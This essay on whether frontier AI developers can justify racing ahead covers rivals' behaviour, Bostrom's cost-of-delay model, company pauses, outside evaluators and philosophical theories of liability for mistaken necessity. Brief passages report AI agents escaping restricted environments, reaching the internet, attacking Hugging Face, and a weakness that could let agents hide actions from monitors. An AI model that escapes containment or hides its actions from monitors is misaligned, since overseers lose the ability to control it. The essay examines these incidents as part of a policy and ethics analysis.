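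*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organization GovAI, describes Anthropic's main justification as a collective action problem, in which the risk depends on what every leading developer does, so less responsible companies could take the lead if Anthropic slowed down alone. An Anthropic executive told *Time* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

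The claim depends first on how close the rivals are. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports Amodei's estimate that the leading American companies usually stay within a few months of each other, and that their lead over Chinese developers seldom exceeds six to 12 months. He has an interest in saying so, but his rivals' behavior supports his estimate. Google released four new frontier models between mid-October and November 18, 2026, while Anthropic was holding back its next training run. A developer could reasonably conclude that others would keep building if it stopped.

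The claim that other developers are less careful is harder to show. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but Amodei admits that similar, less severe incidents happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. He blames some of Anthropic's incidents on its failure to filter out broken training environments, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). Anthropic may still be the most careful of the leading companies, but it would also have to show that its participation makes the whole field safer, since its systems add to its rivals' systems rather than replace them.

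Amodei's answer is a "Race to the Top", in which other companies copy safety techniques that Anthropic publishes and adopt its good practices to compete for staff. When candidates accept a job at Anthropic, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. He reports that after a few candidates do this, the other companies almost always become more interested in the practice. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that candidates may name a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which might give rivals a false impression of why people join. Even if the method works, interest from recruiters does not show how much safer anyone's models became.

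### Relying on a race the developer helped to create

A developer that cites a race may be partly responsible for it, like a man who destroys his Taser and can then survive only by shooting his attacker. Philosophers including Daniel Schwartz, in 2020, and Jonas Haeg, in 2025, have examined defenders who remove their own gentler options. The man is permitted to shoot if necessity depends only on the options he has when he fires, but he might have to hold his fire if it also depends on how he lost the gentler option.

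Both answers are uncomfortable. The first would let people escape the necessity condition by throwing away their Tasers. The second seems to require a man to let someone murder him because of an earlier mistake. One way to avoid both problems is to judge shooting separately from destroying the Taser. Shooting may be permissible because nothing else will now save him, but destroying the Taser was wrong, and he is responsible for the extra harm that resulted. On Haeg's view, earlier choices matter more when the person harmed is not to blame, so this defence is weaker for a developer, which endangers people who have attacked nobody.

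The Taser case differs from the AI race in two ways. Many companies started the race, and OpenAI and Google would very probably be competing even if Anthropic had never existed, so Anthropic removed few options by itself. On the other hand, the man destroyed his Taser once, whereas a developer can add to the pressure on its rivals with every new model. The developer may treat the present race as a fact it has to face, but it can't treat the effect of a model it hasn't yet released that way.

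Amodei concedes that the Race to the Top works better for a leading company, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz discusses Nathan Calvin's complaints about Anthropic, including its deals for $500 billion of computing power, its heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and its comment that "you can’t do safety from second place". Amodei's second essay says that the strategy still works to some extent from second place. If so, Anthropic could reduce its contribution to the race without giving up the strategy.

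The company would have to prove that its example reduces risk by more than the added competition increases it. Suppose, using invented figures, that without the company, rivals would build AI with a 10 percent risk of catastrophe. Its example leads them to take precautions that cut this to 8 percent, but the extra competition leaves less time for safety research and adds 3 percentage points. The total is then 11 percent, so the company has made people less safe even though its rivals improved. If the competition added only 1 point, the total would be 9 percent and the strategy would have worked. Nobody has measured either effect.

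A policy of pausing when well ahead can also create the necessity used to justify continuing. Suppose two companies both promise to pause if they are well ahead, but they are level. Neither pauses, and each can truthfully say it is continuing because the other is still building, even though both might prefer a joint pause. A promise to pause whenever the other does would avoid this problem, provided each could verify that the other had paused.

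Amodei's best defense is that Anthropic has made sacrifices for the sake of caution and has asked others to join it. He answered Calvin with his own list, including strict filtering of dangerous biological requests, a delay in releasing its Mythos model, support for export controls, and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic gave up a great deal by doing these things, though he thinks other considerations sometimes forced it to. In September 2026 Amodei also publicly called for the whole industry to slow down, so critics could no longer accuse Anthropic of claiming that joint restraint was impossible without having proposed it.

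But the race is only part of Amodei's reason for building AI. In November he called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", citing AI's benefits and his belief that companies can build it safely. If a pause would be undesirable even when everyone joined it, then rivals' behavior is not what makes building necessary. He says that the risks can be very small with the right choices, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Yet Infobae reports that one of the company's safety leaders put the chance that AI kills everyone above 10 percent. Anthropic would have to explain whose estimate decides when it stops, and why.

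### Bostrom's model of the cost of delay

The claim that delay costs lives has its most careful defense in Bostrom's paper on the timing of superintelligence. Let x be the chance that launching it kills everyone at once. On Bostrom's figures of 40 remaining years without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, an immediate launch raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which gives his limit of about 97 percent. He gets 1,400 years by supposing that medicine would hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would fall to one third.

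In the general version, m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after AI, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of life before and after. Launching now is better than never launching if

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) ÷ (q₁ × m₀).

This limit depends heavily on how much people value the distant future. Discounting each future year by 3 percent, one of the rates Bostrom uses, adds 0.03 to both death rates. The limit then falls from 97 to about 44 percent, because most of the 1,400 years are far away. If life after AI were also twice as good, the limit would be about 72 percent.

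Bostrom's more detailed models of when to launch divide the wait into two phases, before and after AI developers have a system that could be deployed as artificial general intelligence. Safety researchers can study only weaker systems until the second phase, when they can study the real one. He therefore expects safety research to advance very rapidly for the first weeks or months of that phase and fast for about a year, followed by diminishing returns. For many of the models' settings, the best plan, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to reach the second phase quickly and pause there for some months or a few years.

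Bostrom also models a developer that does not know how dangerous its system is. The developer initially treats seven levels of risk, from 1 to 99 percent, as equally likely, so its average estimate is 50 percent. A system with risk r fails each safety test with probability r. If the system does not improve between tests, one pass lowers the average estimate to about 20 percent and a second to about 12 percent. Under the best policy, the developer launches early if the system keeps passing and waits if it keeps failing. Bostrom notes that this is valuable only if the people in charge are willing to let the results change their decision.

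The paper supports a limited delay at a particular time and a launch decision that depends on evidence, so it does not support building at full speed regardless of test results.

### Replies to the model

In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the accelerationism he finds in Bostrom's paper abhorrent in present circumstances. At 58, he worries that an AI catastrophe will kill him before he reaches 65. In Bostrom's model, older people should generally favor an earlier launch than younger people, because they have less time to wait for a cure. Bostrom acknowledges the conflicts of interest between old and young, or sick and healthy, but a single launch date would still impose the risk one group prefers on the other.

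A gain in average life expectancy is not enough to justify imposing a risk on people. A treatment that was certain to kill 97 out of every 100 people and gave the other three 1,400 years each would raise average life expectancy from 40 to 42 years, but nobody would think this justified giving it to people without their consent. The same principle applies to superintelligence, although there everyone would face the same gamble. Bostrom's later models allow for people who dislike gambling with their lives, but the usual degree of caution from health economics would lower the simple model's limit on acceptable risk only to about 93 percent.

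Another assumption makes short delays look worse than they are. In the model, everyone has a 1 in 40 (2.5 percent) chance of dying each year before AI. About 170,000 people actually die each day, or roughly 0.8 percent of the population a year. A constant rate of 2.5 percent gives the right average lifespan but moves many deaths from later decades into the next few years. If AI risk is now 20 percent, a year's delay must lower it by about 2 percentage points to be worthwhile at the model's death rate, but only by about 0.6 points at the real rate.

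The advice to hurry to harbor also assumes that a developer can stop when it gets there. If rivals are only a few months behind, as Amodei says, a developer that has just reached the second phase may not have time for a year-long pause. A developer that cites the race to justify speed therefore has a weaker case for also relying on Bostrom's model. The second phase may also be unsafe. The model puts most of the danger at launch, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from inside a test environment.

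A reader on the online forum LessWrong predicted that people would quote the paper as general support for acceleration and retreat to its narrow assumptions when challenged. Bostrom himself apparently replied that the interests of people now alive may be one part of a more plausible moral view, like a caucus in a "moral parliament", and that the parts are worth examining one at a time. That is reasonable for a philosopher, but a developer has to weigh all the parts together, including the analysis centered on humanity's survival that Bostrom says he set aside.

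### Whether waiting was possible

In his September essay, Amodei said that pausing made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling powerful ones. He called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He wrote that developers could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong if slowing down gave them even an extra year or two and they used it for safety research.

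This estimate of how much waiting would help comes from a developer. Anyone who accepts it can hardly call full-speed development necessary, unless waiting was impossible or would have given the lead to someone worse. Events in the following months give some evidence about both exceptions.

OpenAI paused first, after one of its research models exploited a configuration error in September and gained limited access to the internet. It stopped training its most capable models and set teams of AI agents to try to escape from its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in widely used software and ways to reach the live internet, according to a company statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI repaired what they found and resumed training on October 1, after 11 days.

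Anthropic's delay was longer and did not follow an incident. On November 30, Amodei announced that the company had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Business Standard's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* reports that the company moved staff to security work and fixed more than 18,000 security issues. Anthropic also paused general release of new frontier models and would wait 14 days before using a new advanced model to help build its successors. Amodei wants Congress to require every company to wait 60 to 90 days.

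A company could therefore wait several weeks, even when acting alone, and both companies used the time to find real faults. This counts against any developer that says it cannot spare a few weeks for tests. It also weakens the strongest version of Anthropic's argument in February, since the company slowed down while a competitor was releasing new models. But neither pause shows that one company could safely wait a year. According to *Same Song, New Ticker* on Tech Trenches, a critic's blog, Amodei said that an earlier delay, holding back Mythos from February to June, probably used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

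The pauses were small compared with the speed of progress. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported on November 5 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate, and says METR attributed, with great uncertainty, about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. If the rate doubled for a year, Anthropic gained an extra year's progress at the old pace. Stopping all progress for six weeks would cancel only about three months of that gain, and the company delayed just one training run.

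A longer wait would have needed other companies to join. After the September essay, Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all expressed support. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk thought research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Competitors that agreed on limits would risk breaking antitrust law, so Amodei asked the American government for an exemption.

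Governments were less willing to slow AI development. Alberto Romero reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. The two governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, but they did not agree to wait.

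After September, each leading American company had evidence that its rivals might accept a joint slowdown. The companies resembled Lazar's three defenders, who could all avoid killing if they acted together. A company could reasonably believe that it needed government help to carry out a joint plan. But it could no longer say that its rivals would certainly refuse, and the law allowed modest steps without an exemption, such as each company publishing its own waiting period.

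### Whether outsiders can check the evidence

Tech Trenches, a critic of the company, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pretraining or will see when it begins. Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. Before its shares began trading, it told investors in a stock-market filing that it had delayed a new base model by more than a month. A false statement in the filing could bring legal penalties, so even Tech Trenches believes that the company delayed something. The filing is better evidence of a delay than an essay is, but it does not show how long Anthropic would otherwise have taken or how much risk the delay removed.

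Embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company with access similar to its staff's, could help with such questions. Anthropic committed to them in September, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. By October 15, six METR employees had offices, company computers and access to internal systems at Anthropic, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They had no access to customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic could not veto METR's findings but could require narrow redactions, and METR could publicly object to the redactions. Other evaluators had less access, and some needed permission to publish.

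METR's November report, produced under a separate arrangement, shows both the value and the limits of outside access. In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the latest internal model made them up to 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because a company does not speed up as much as its individual employees do. METR's own estimate was a twofold acceleration.

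But readers cannot check much of that work. Infobae reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful for its conclusions, and that METR acknowledged the public would have to trust its judgment more than was ideal. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that explaining what drove the speedup was commercially sensitive and risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster".

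The second reason is a good reason for secrecy, because publishing such a roadmap would increase the danger METR was studying. Commercial sensitivity is a weaker reason to the people who bear the risk. Because METR saw the evidence, someone judging it doesn't have to assume that the hidden parts are as bad for Anthropic as possible. A second evaluator that Anthropic did not choose could check METR's interpretation without making anything public.

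METR is fairly independent of the companies. Scripps News reports in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though developers give it free use of their models. A greater concern is that METR depends on companies for access, and a company can choose which evaluators to invite back.

Giving evaluators access does not oblige a company to act on what they find, either. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought the report showed Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy. McCandlish said that Anthropic would publish its own account of where it stood. Anthropic revised the policy four times between February and July 8. Some revisions may have been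 minor, but thresholds that a company can rewrite itself give outsiders less assurance than a rule that someone else enforces.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports a similar gap at OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organization, found a weakness that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitors. OpenAI said it had repaired every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but neither organization had verified the repairs when they published their findings on October 22.

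Embedded evaluators are well placed to check repairs like these, to record planned training dates in advance, and to test whether a company is as careful as it says. But they cannot observe what would happen if the company stopped building. Evaluators inside several rival companies could at least compare the companies' plans and precautions, if they were allowed to share what they saw.

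## When a reasonable judgment of necessity turns out false

A developer could run every reasonable test, let outside evaluators check its work, weigh the risks correctly on its evidence, and still be wrong that building a risky system was necessary. For example, the pandemic it feared might never have been coming, and the system it thought was safe might kill a million people. If necessity depends only on the evidence, the developer did nothing wrong, which seems to leave the victims with no claim against it. If necessity depends only on the facts, the developer acted wrongly even though any careful person would have made the same choice.

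Many philosophers use the evidence to decide how a person should act and whether she is to blame, and the facts to decide who must bear the harm from a mistake. If either the person who made a reasonable mistake or an innocent stranger has to suffer for it, it seems fairer for the harm to fall on the person who chose to act. Thomson's argument that a neighbor's ignorance doesn't make a burn any less bad fits this division, because it concerns what the victim suffers rather than what the neighbor should have known.

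### The homeowner and the driver

Jeff McMahan examined two such mistakes in 2005, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes both. In one, a homeowner mistakes an escaped murderer's innocent twin for the murderer and aims her shotgun at the twin, who can save himself only by killing her. In the other, a woman who maintains her car well and always drives carefully loses control of it through no fault of her own. It will kill a pedestrian unless he blows it up with a grenade, which will kill her.

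McMahan thinks both women are liable to defensive harm, although neither is to blame. On his responsibility account, a person who poses an unjust threat is liable if she is morally responsible for it. Michael Otsuka, who holds a similar view, says a threatener is morally responsible if she is of sound mind, controls her actions and knows they are dangerous. The homeowner knows what a shotgun does, and the driver knows cars sometimes kill people. Each takes a moral gamble, and if it turns out badly, fairness requires her to bear the harm.

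This account may require too little for someone to count as responsible. Suppose a terrorist has rigged a man's phone so that his next call will set off a bomb. McMahan says the caller is not liable, because he has no reason to suspect anything. But a rigged phone is possible, though much less likely than a car accident, so a small difference in probability decides who may be killed. The pedestrian also knew that walking beside a road was risky. And if the escaped murderer was known to kill children, a homeowner with a child upstairs might reasonably think she was morally required to shoot, which makes it odd to call her choice a gamble.

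Jonathan Quong's moral status account treats the homeowner and the driver differently. According to Fabre (2021), in *Harming, Rescuing and the Necessity Constraint on Defensive Force*, Quong holds a person liable if she threatens a right that people normally have and that her victim actually has, and her act is permissible on her evidence only on the assumption that he lacks it. The homeowner is liable because she assumes that the twin has lost his right not to be shot. The driver makes no such assumption about the pedestrian, so she is not liable. Lang (2022), in *Defensive Liability and the Moral Status Account*, notes that on this view someone in the homeowner's position can be entirely blameless and still be liable.

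Critics object that Quong's defense of the driver compares the risk of one trip with the benefits of all driving. The fact that ambulances also use the road does not help justify a drive to the movies. By the same reasoning, a developer could not justify releasing one dangerous model by citing AI's benefits to medicine.

Bas van der Vossen argues that someone is liable if and only if she acts in a way that gives a possible victim enough evidence to believe that she poses an unjust threat, whether or not she actually poses one. The homeowner becomes liable by aiming at a man who has done nothing, and the driver by hurtling toward the pedestrian. But the twin may be liable too, because his coming to the door gave the homeowner good evidence that the murderer had arrived, and it is hard to believe that he lost his right to life by looking like his brother.

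Van der Vossen supports his view with a version of Jackson's drug case in which a person kills an apparent murderer. The philosophers Rivera-López and Venezia reply that the case does not establish his view. They think liability depends on the facts, but they consider whether permission to act may sometimes depend on the evidence. If both are true, the homeowner could be permitted to shoot a man who had not lost his right not to be shot.

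Bolinger, in *The Moral Grounds of Reasonably Mistaken Self-Defense* (2021), argues instead that some reasonable mistakes violate nobody's rights. Defenders under pressure are bound to make some mistakes, so people are entitled to a fair distribution of the risk, and she thinks what is fair depends partly on social norms about threatening signals. Pointing a realistic toy gun is such a signal, but ringing a doorbell presumably isn't. Almost everyone whom AI endangers is like the person at the door, because they have done nothing that would make it fair for them to suffer the harm from a developer's mistake.

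### A developer who is wrong about the lesser evil

Unlike the homeowner, a developer who claims necessity can admit that everyone has kept their right not to be harmed. It says that preventing a greater evil justifies the risk. Suppose this was reasonable on its evidence, but the danger it cited did not exist and its system is about to cause a catastrophe. For a company, liability need not mean violence. It could mean that others may shut down its system and make it bear the losses. The accounts give these verdicts:

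| | The homeowner | The careful driver | The mistaken developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Responsibility account** | Liable | Liable | Liable, because it knowingly took a dangerous gamble |
| **Moral status account** | Liable | Not liable | Not liable, because it did not assume that anyone lacked a right |
| **Evidence-relative account** | Liable | Liable | Liable only if its conduct gives others enough evidence of an unjust threat |

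AI developers fit the responsibility account better than the driver does, because they had years to think and estimated the danger themselves. They could borrow the objection about the child upstairs and say that they felt morally required to build. But unlike someone whose house is broken into, they chose to enter the business, and often raised billions of dollars to do so.

A developer that publishes alarming test results gives people evidence that it threatens them, but one that hides the same results may not. The evidence-relative account therefore has the awkward consequence that the secretive developer could escape liability when the open one does not, even if their systems are equally dangerous.

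David Clark objected in 2026 that, on Quong's account, people cannot be liable when they wrongly think they have a lesser-evil justification. Suppose an engineer is about to divert a trolley onto a workman to save what look like five people on the main track but are dummies left by a film crew. She knows that the workman has a right to life, and reasonably but wrongly believes that saving five lives overrides it. On Quong's account she is not liable, though the homeowner is. Yet both are about to kill an innocent man needlessly, and the engineer's acknowledgment of the workman's rights does little for him.

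Clark raises two further objections. The first is that people can also make themselves liable by wrongly thinking that their actions endanger nobody, which is not a mistake about anybody's rights. The second is that the best interpretation of treating people "as if" they lack rights supports Thomson's account, on which anyone about to violate a right is liable, including the careful driver. The September 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports these objections but no reply from Quong.

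Quong could answer that the workman may sometimes defend himself despite the engineer's immunity. He thinks people may give their own lives extra weight, and may sometimes kill a threatener who is not liable. But the threatener has the same permission, so she may fight back. In the AI case, that permission would let a mistaken developer resist the people it was about to harm.

Another possible answer is that a person may be liable for treating other people's claims as weaker than they are. A developer that sets w at 1, giving no extra weight to harming innocent people, might be liable for this reason. This would not cover a developer that chose a suitable weight and was wrong only about the probabilities, so Clark's objection still seems correct about the developers that reasoned most carefully.

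A broader theory could avoid the problem. *In defense of no one* (Bowen and Goodrich 2025) argues that people can be liable for threatening to act impermissibly, even if they wrong nobody in particular. If the engineer's act is impermissible on the facts, her assumptions about the workman's rights no longer matter. But the dispute then shifts to whether her act was impermissible, since someone who judges permissibility by the evidence will say that she acted permissibly.

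Liability might also come in degrees. In *Killing Minimally Responsible Threats*, Bazargan (2014) proposes that a mistaken but reasonable threatener is liable only to harm equal to what she risked, multiplied by her degree of responsibility. Harming her more than that needs a lesser-evil justification. The driver is liable to very little because she risked very little. If a developer takes a 5 percent risk of killing eight billion people, the expected toll is 400 million deaths, and multiplying by even a 1 percent degree of responsibility leaves 4 million. On this proposal, a low probability of disaster doesn't make a developer's liability negligible, as it does a driver's.

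### Blame, compensation and the duty to stop

Whether the developer is to blame depends on its evidence and how well it gathered that evidence. The catastrophe does not make it blameworthy if it inquired properly and reasoned well. But it is to blame for leaving alerts unread even if nothing goes wrong, just as Clifford's shipowner, who stifled his doubts about his ship, is to blame even if the ship comes home safely.

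Compensation depends much more on what happened. If the victims of a justified lesser evil can claim compensation, the victims of a mistaken one should have at least as good a claim. An American court reached a similar result in *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910). During a storm in Duluth, a crew kept their ship tied to a dock because leaving would have been dangerous. The waves drove the ship against the dock, causing $500 of damage. The court accepted that the crew had acted prudently but made the shipowner pay, because he had saved his own property at the dock owner's expense.

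In *Mistaken Defense and the Unbundling of Rights*, Clark (2025) considers people who only appear to be attacking, such as a bluffer with an unloaded gun. He thinks the bluffer keeps his right not to be harmed but loses the benefits that usually come with it, including the standing to complain or claim compensation. The same might apply to a developer that, to impress investors, exaggerated how powerful its system was. If a government then shut down the harmless system, the developer could hardly demand compensation for its losses.

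A reasonable mistake stops being reasonable when better evidence arrives. If the homeowner hears her visitor explain himself convincingly, she must lower the shotgun, even if raising it was sensible. Fabre points out that many attacks happen in stages, and the attacker can decide at each stage whether to continue. An attacker who could still stop cannot demand that his victim run away to spare him from being killed in self-defense. He can no longer stop the attack once he has fired a gun or released a poison.

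AI development also happens in stages. A developer can stop before training, after testing or after a limited release, so it needs a justification for each step. OpenAI's 11-day pause shows that a developer can act on new evidence even during training. But once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it, it can't take them back. It therefore needs better evidence before a step it can't reverse, and until it takes such a step, it can't justifiably tell the public that adapting to its system is their problem.

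### Whether the people at risk may resist

Philosophers disagree about whether an innocent person may resist someone who is justified in harming him. In one version of the trolley case, the workman can stop the engineer only by throwing a grenade that will kill her and destroy the switch, and the five people on the main track will then die. Steinhoff thinks he may throw it because she threatens him with a harm he is not liable to. McMahan thinks he may not kill her, because she is justified, but may save himself by jamming the switch without harming her. Helen Frowe says he may not do even that, because the engineer is morally required to save the five.

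All three assume that the engineer's justification is genuine. If the five people are dummies, she has no justification on the facts, so McMahan's reason for forbidding force no longer applies. On this approach, a mistaken developer would have little ground to complain if the people it endangered stopped it by harmless means.

But people deciding whether to resist don't know that the developer is mistaken. Like the developer, they have to judge by their evidence and satisfy the necessity condition. Violence against a company or its staff would almost certainly fail that condition. It would harm people who are not liable and be unlikely to prevent a catastrophe while other companies continued, and gentler means remain, including lawsuits, legislation and peaceful protest. Even Kaufmyn's nonviolent blockade was hard to call necessary. Regulation is the closest real equivalent to jamming the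 switch, because a government can stop a project without injuring anybody.

A right to compensation does not always include a right to resist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of homeowners whose houses are demolished for a new road. They have a claim to payment, but it does not follow that they may fight off the demolition crew. Their case differs from AI development, though, because a public authority normally decides on the road and offers compensation before the work starts.

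When a threatener is honestly mistaken, resisters may also have a duty to help them avoid acting on the mistake. In one of Fabre's cases, Albert has good reason to fear a violent woman named Carla and does not know that she has an identical twin, Betty. Betty learns that if she goes to a party, Albert will mistake her for Carla and attack, and she will survive only by killing him. Fabre thinks Betty wrongs Albert if she goes anyway, because she could stay home with little sacrifice and people owe it to each other not to expose one another to the risk of committing a terrible wrong. Similarly, an outside researcher who discovers why a developer's estimate is wrong should try to tell the developer before treating it as an enemy.

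### When nobody is left to compensate

Compensation makes it easier to use both standards. Society can let people act on reasonable evidence partly because those they harm by mistake can receive some compensation afterwards. If an AI catastrophe kills everyone, nobody will be left to pay or receive it.

Compensation would fail even for disasters far smaller than extinction. At $10 million a life, a little less than American regulators use, a disaster that killed ten million people would do $100 trillion of damage, most of the world economy's annual output. If a company worth $1 trillion takes a 1 percent risk of such a disaster, the expected damage is $1 trillion. But the company can't pay more than it has, so it would expect to lose only $10 billion to lawsuits, one hundredth of the expected damage.

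No developer could come close to affording to pay everyone beforehand for the risk. A 5 percent chance of death, valued in the same way, would cost $500,000 a person, or $4,000 trillion for eight billion people, which is more than 30 times the world's annual output. The calculation is crude, since people value their lives differently and many would refuse any sum for a risk that large.

This supports stricter demands on the developer before it acts. A lesser-evil justification is tolerable partly because the victims can claim compensation. If a judge sets the weight w for cases where victims are compensated, she should set it higher where they cannot be. She could also require insurance against smaller disasters, or refuse to let a company risk causing much more harm than it could pay for.

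This argument has limits, because people let a careful driver drive even though she could not compensate a pedestrian she killed. However, the pedestrian's family can receive compensation, the risk from her trip is tiny, and he imposes similar risks on others when he drives. A developer could also point out, correctly, that nobody can compensate people who die of disease while it waits, and those deaths belong in the comparison. But the developer has a special duty to answer for harm it causes, and it has no similar duty to everyone its system might have saved. Because victims of extinction could not be compensated, it is reasonable to demand more evidence and a larger benefit before taking the risk, but this does not show that every risk of extinction, however small, is forbidden.

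### How results distort judgments of what was reasonable

Someone who means to judge a decision by the evidence may end up judging it by the result. Psychologists distinguish two biases that can cause this. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) explains that hindsight bias changes how likely an outcome seems once people know it happened, while outcome bias changes how good a decision seems even when the probabilities stay the same.

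Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated hindsight bias in 1975 by having people read the same passage about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Those who did not know the result put the chance of a British victory at about 34 percent, while those who had been told that the British won judged that it had been about 57 percent. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey tested outcome bias in 1988. In one of their cases, a surgeon operates on a heart patient knowing that 8 percent of such patients die. People rated the decision to operate as worse if the patient died, although everyone had read the same 8 percent figure.

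In *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias* (2022), Kneer and Skoczeń ran ten preregistered experiments with 2,043 participants, comparing judgments of conduct that led to harm with judgments of conduct that had a neutral outcome. When harm occurred, people thought it had been more probable, and as a result they judged the agent more negligent and more culpable. An evidence-relative standard does little to prevent this, because a juror who thinks the danger was obvious will sincerely believe she is judging the agent by the evidence he had.

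Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski found a similar effect in 1995 when they asked people about a city's precautions against a flood. Some had to decide beforehand whether the city should pay a guard to watch a bridge, and 24 percent said it should. Others were told that the city had not done so and that a flood had followed, and 57 percent of them called the city negligent. A warning about hindsight made no significant difference.

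The outcome of a decision affects punishment more directly than it affects blame. *They should have known better* asked people to judge a driver in two studies, one of which had 341 participants. The outcome had a fairly slight effect on blame, mostly through judgments of negligence. But most participants chose heavy punishment only when the driver had been negligent and the outcome was bad. A developer whose carelessness happens to do no damage can therefore expect much lighter treatment than it deserves.

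Hindsight bias may be partly rational. The philosopher Brian Hedden argues in "Hindsight Bias Is Not a Bias" (2019) that an outcome can be evidence of how likely it was. Suppose a judge thinks it equally likely that a company's evidence supported a 1 percent or a 20 percent risk of catastrophe, so her average estimate is 10.5 percent. If a catastrophe follows, she should raise her estimate to about 19 percent, because catastrophes happen more often when the evidence supports a high risk. If none follows, she should lower it only to about 9.5 percent.

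This defense does not apply where people already know the probability, as they did in the surgeon's case. Kneer and Skoczeń also tested whether the effect was a mistake rather than assuming it was. Hedden's argument suggests that an AI developer could record its evidence and estimates before it acts, so that a judge has less reason to guess at them from the result.

In *No luck for moral luck*, Kneer and Machery (2019) found that outcomes affected moral judgments when different people judged the lucky and unlucky agents. When the same people judged both, the vast majority found them equally blameworthy. Someone assessing a developer after a safe release could therefore imagine the same decision followed by a disaster and ask whether she would judge the developer differently.

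That exercise matters more for AI than for floods, because nobody will be left to judge a decision that leads to extinction. People will only be able to look back at gambles that humanity survived, so they will mostly need to correct for the tendency to think a risky decision was reasonable because it ended well, rather than the tendency to overestimate how foreseeable a disaster was. A company could counter this bias by having outside experts judge the decision from the written record before anyone knows the result.
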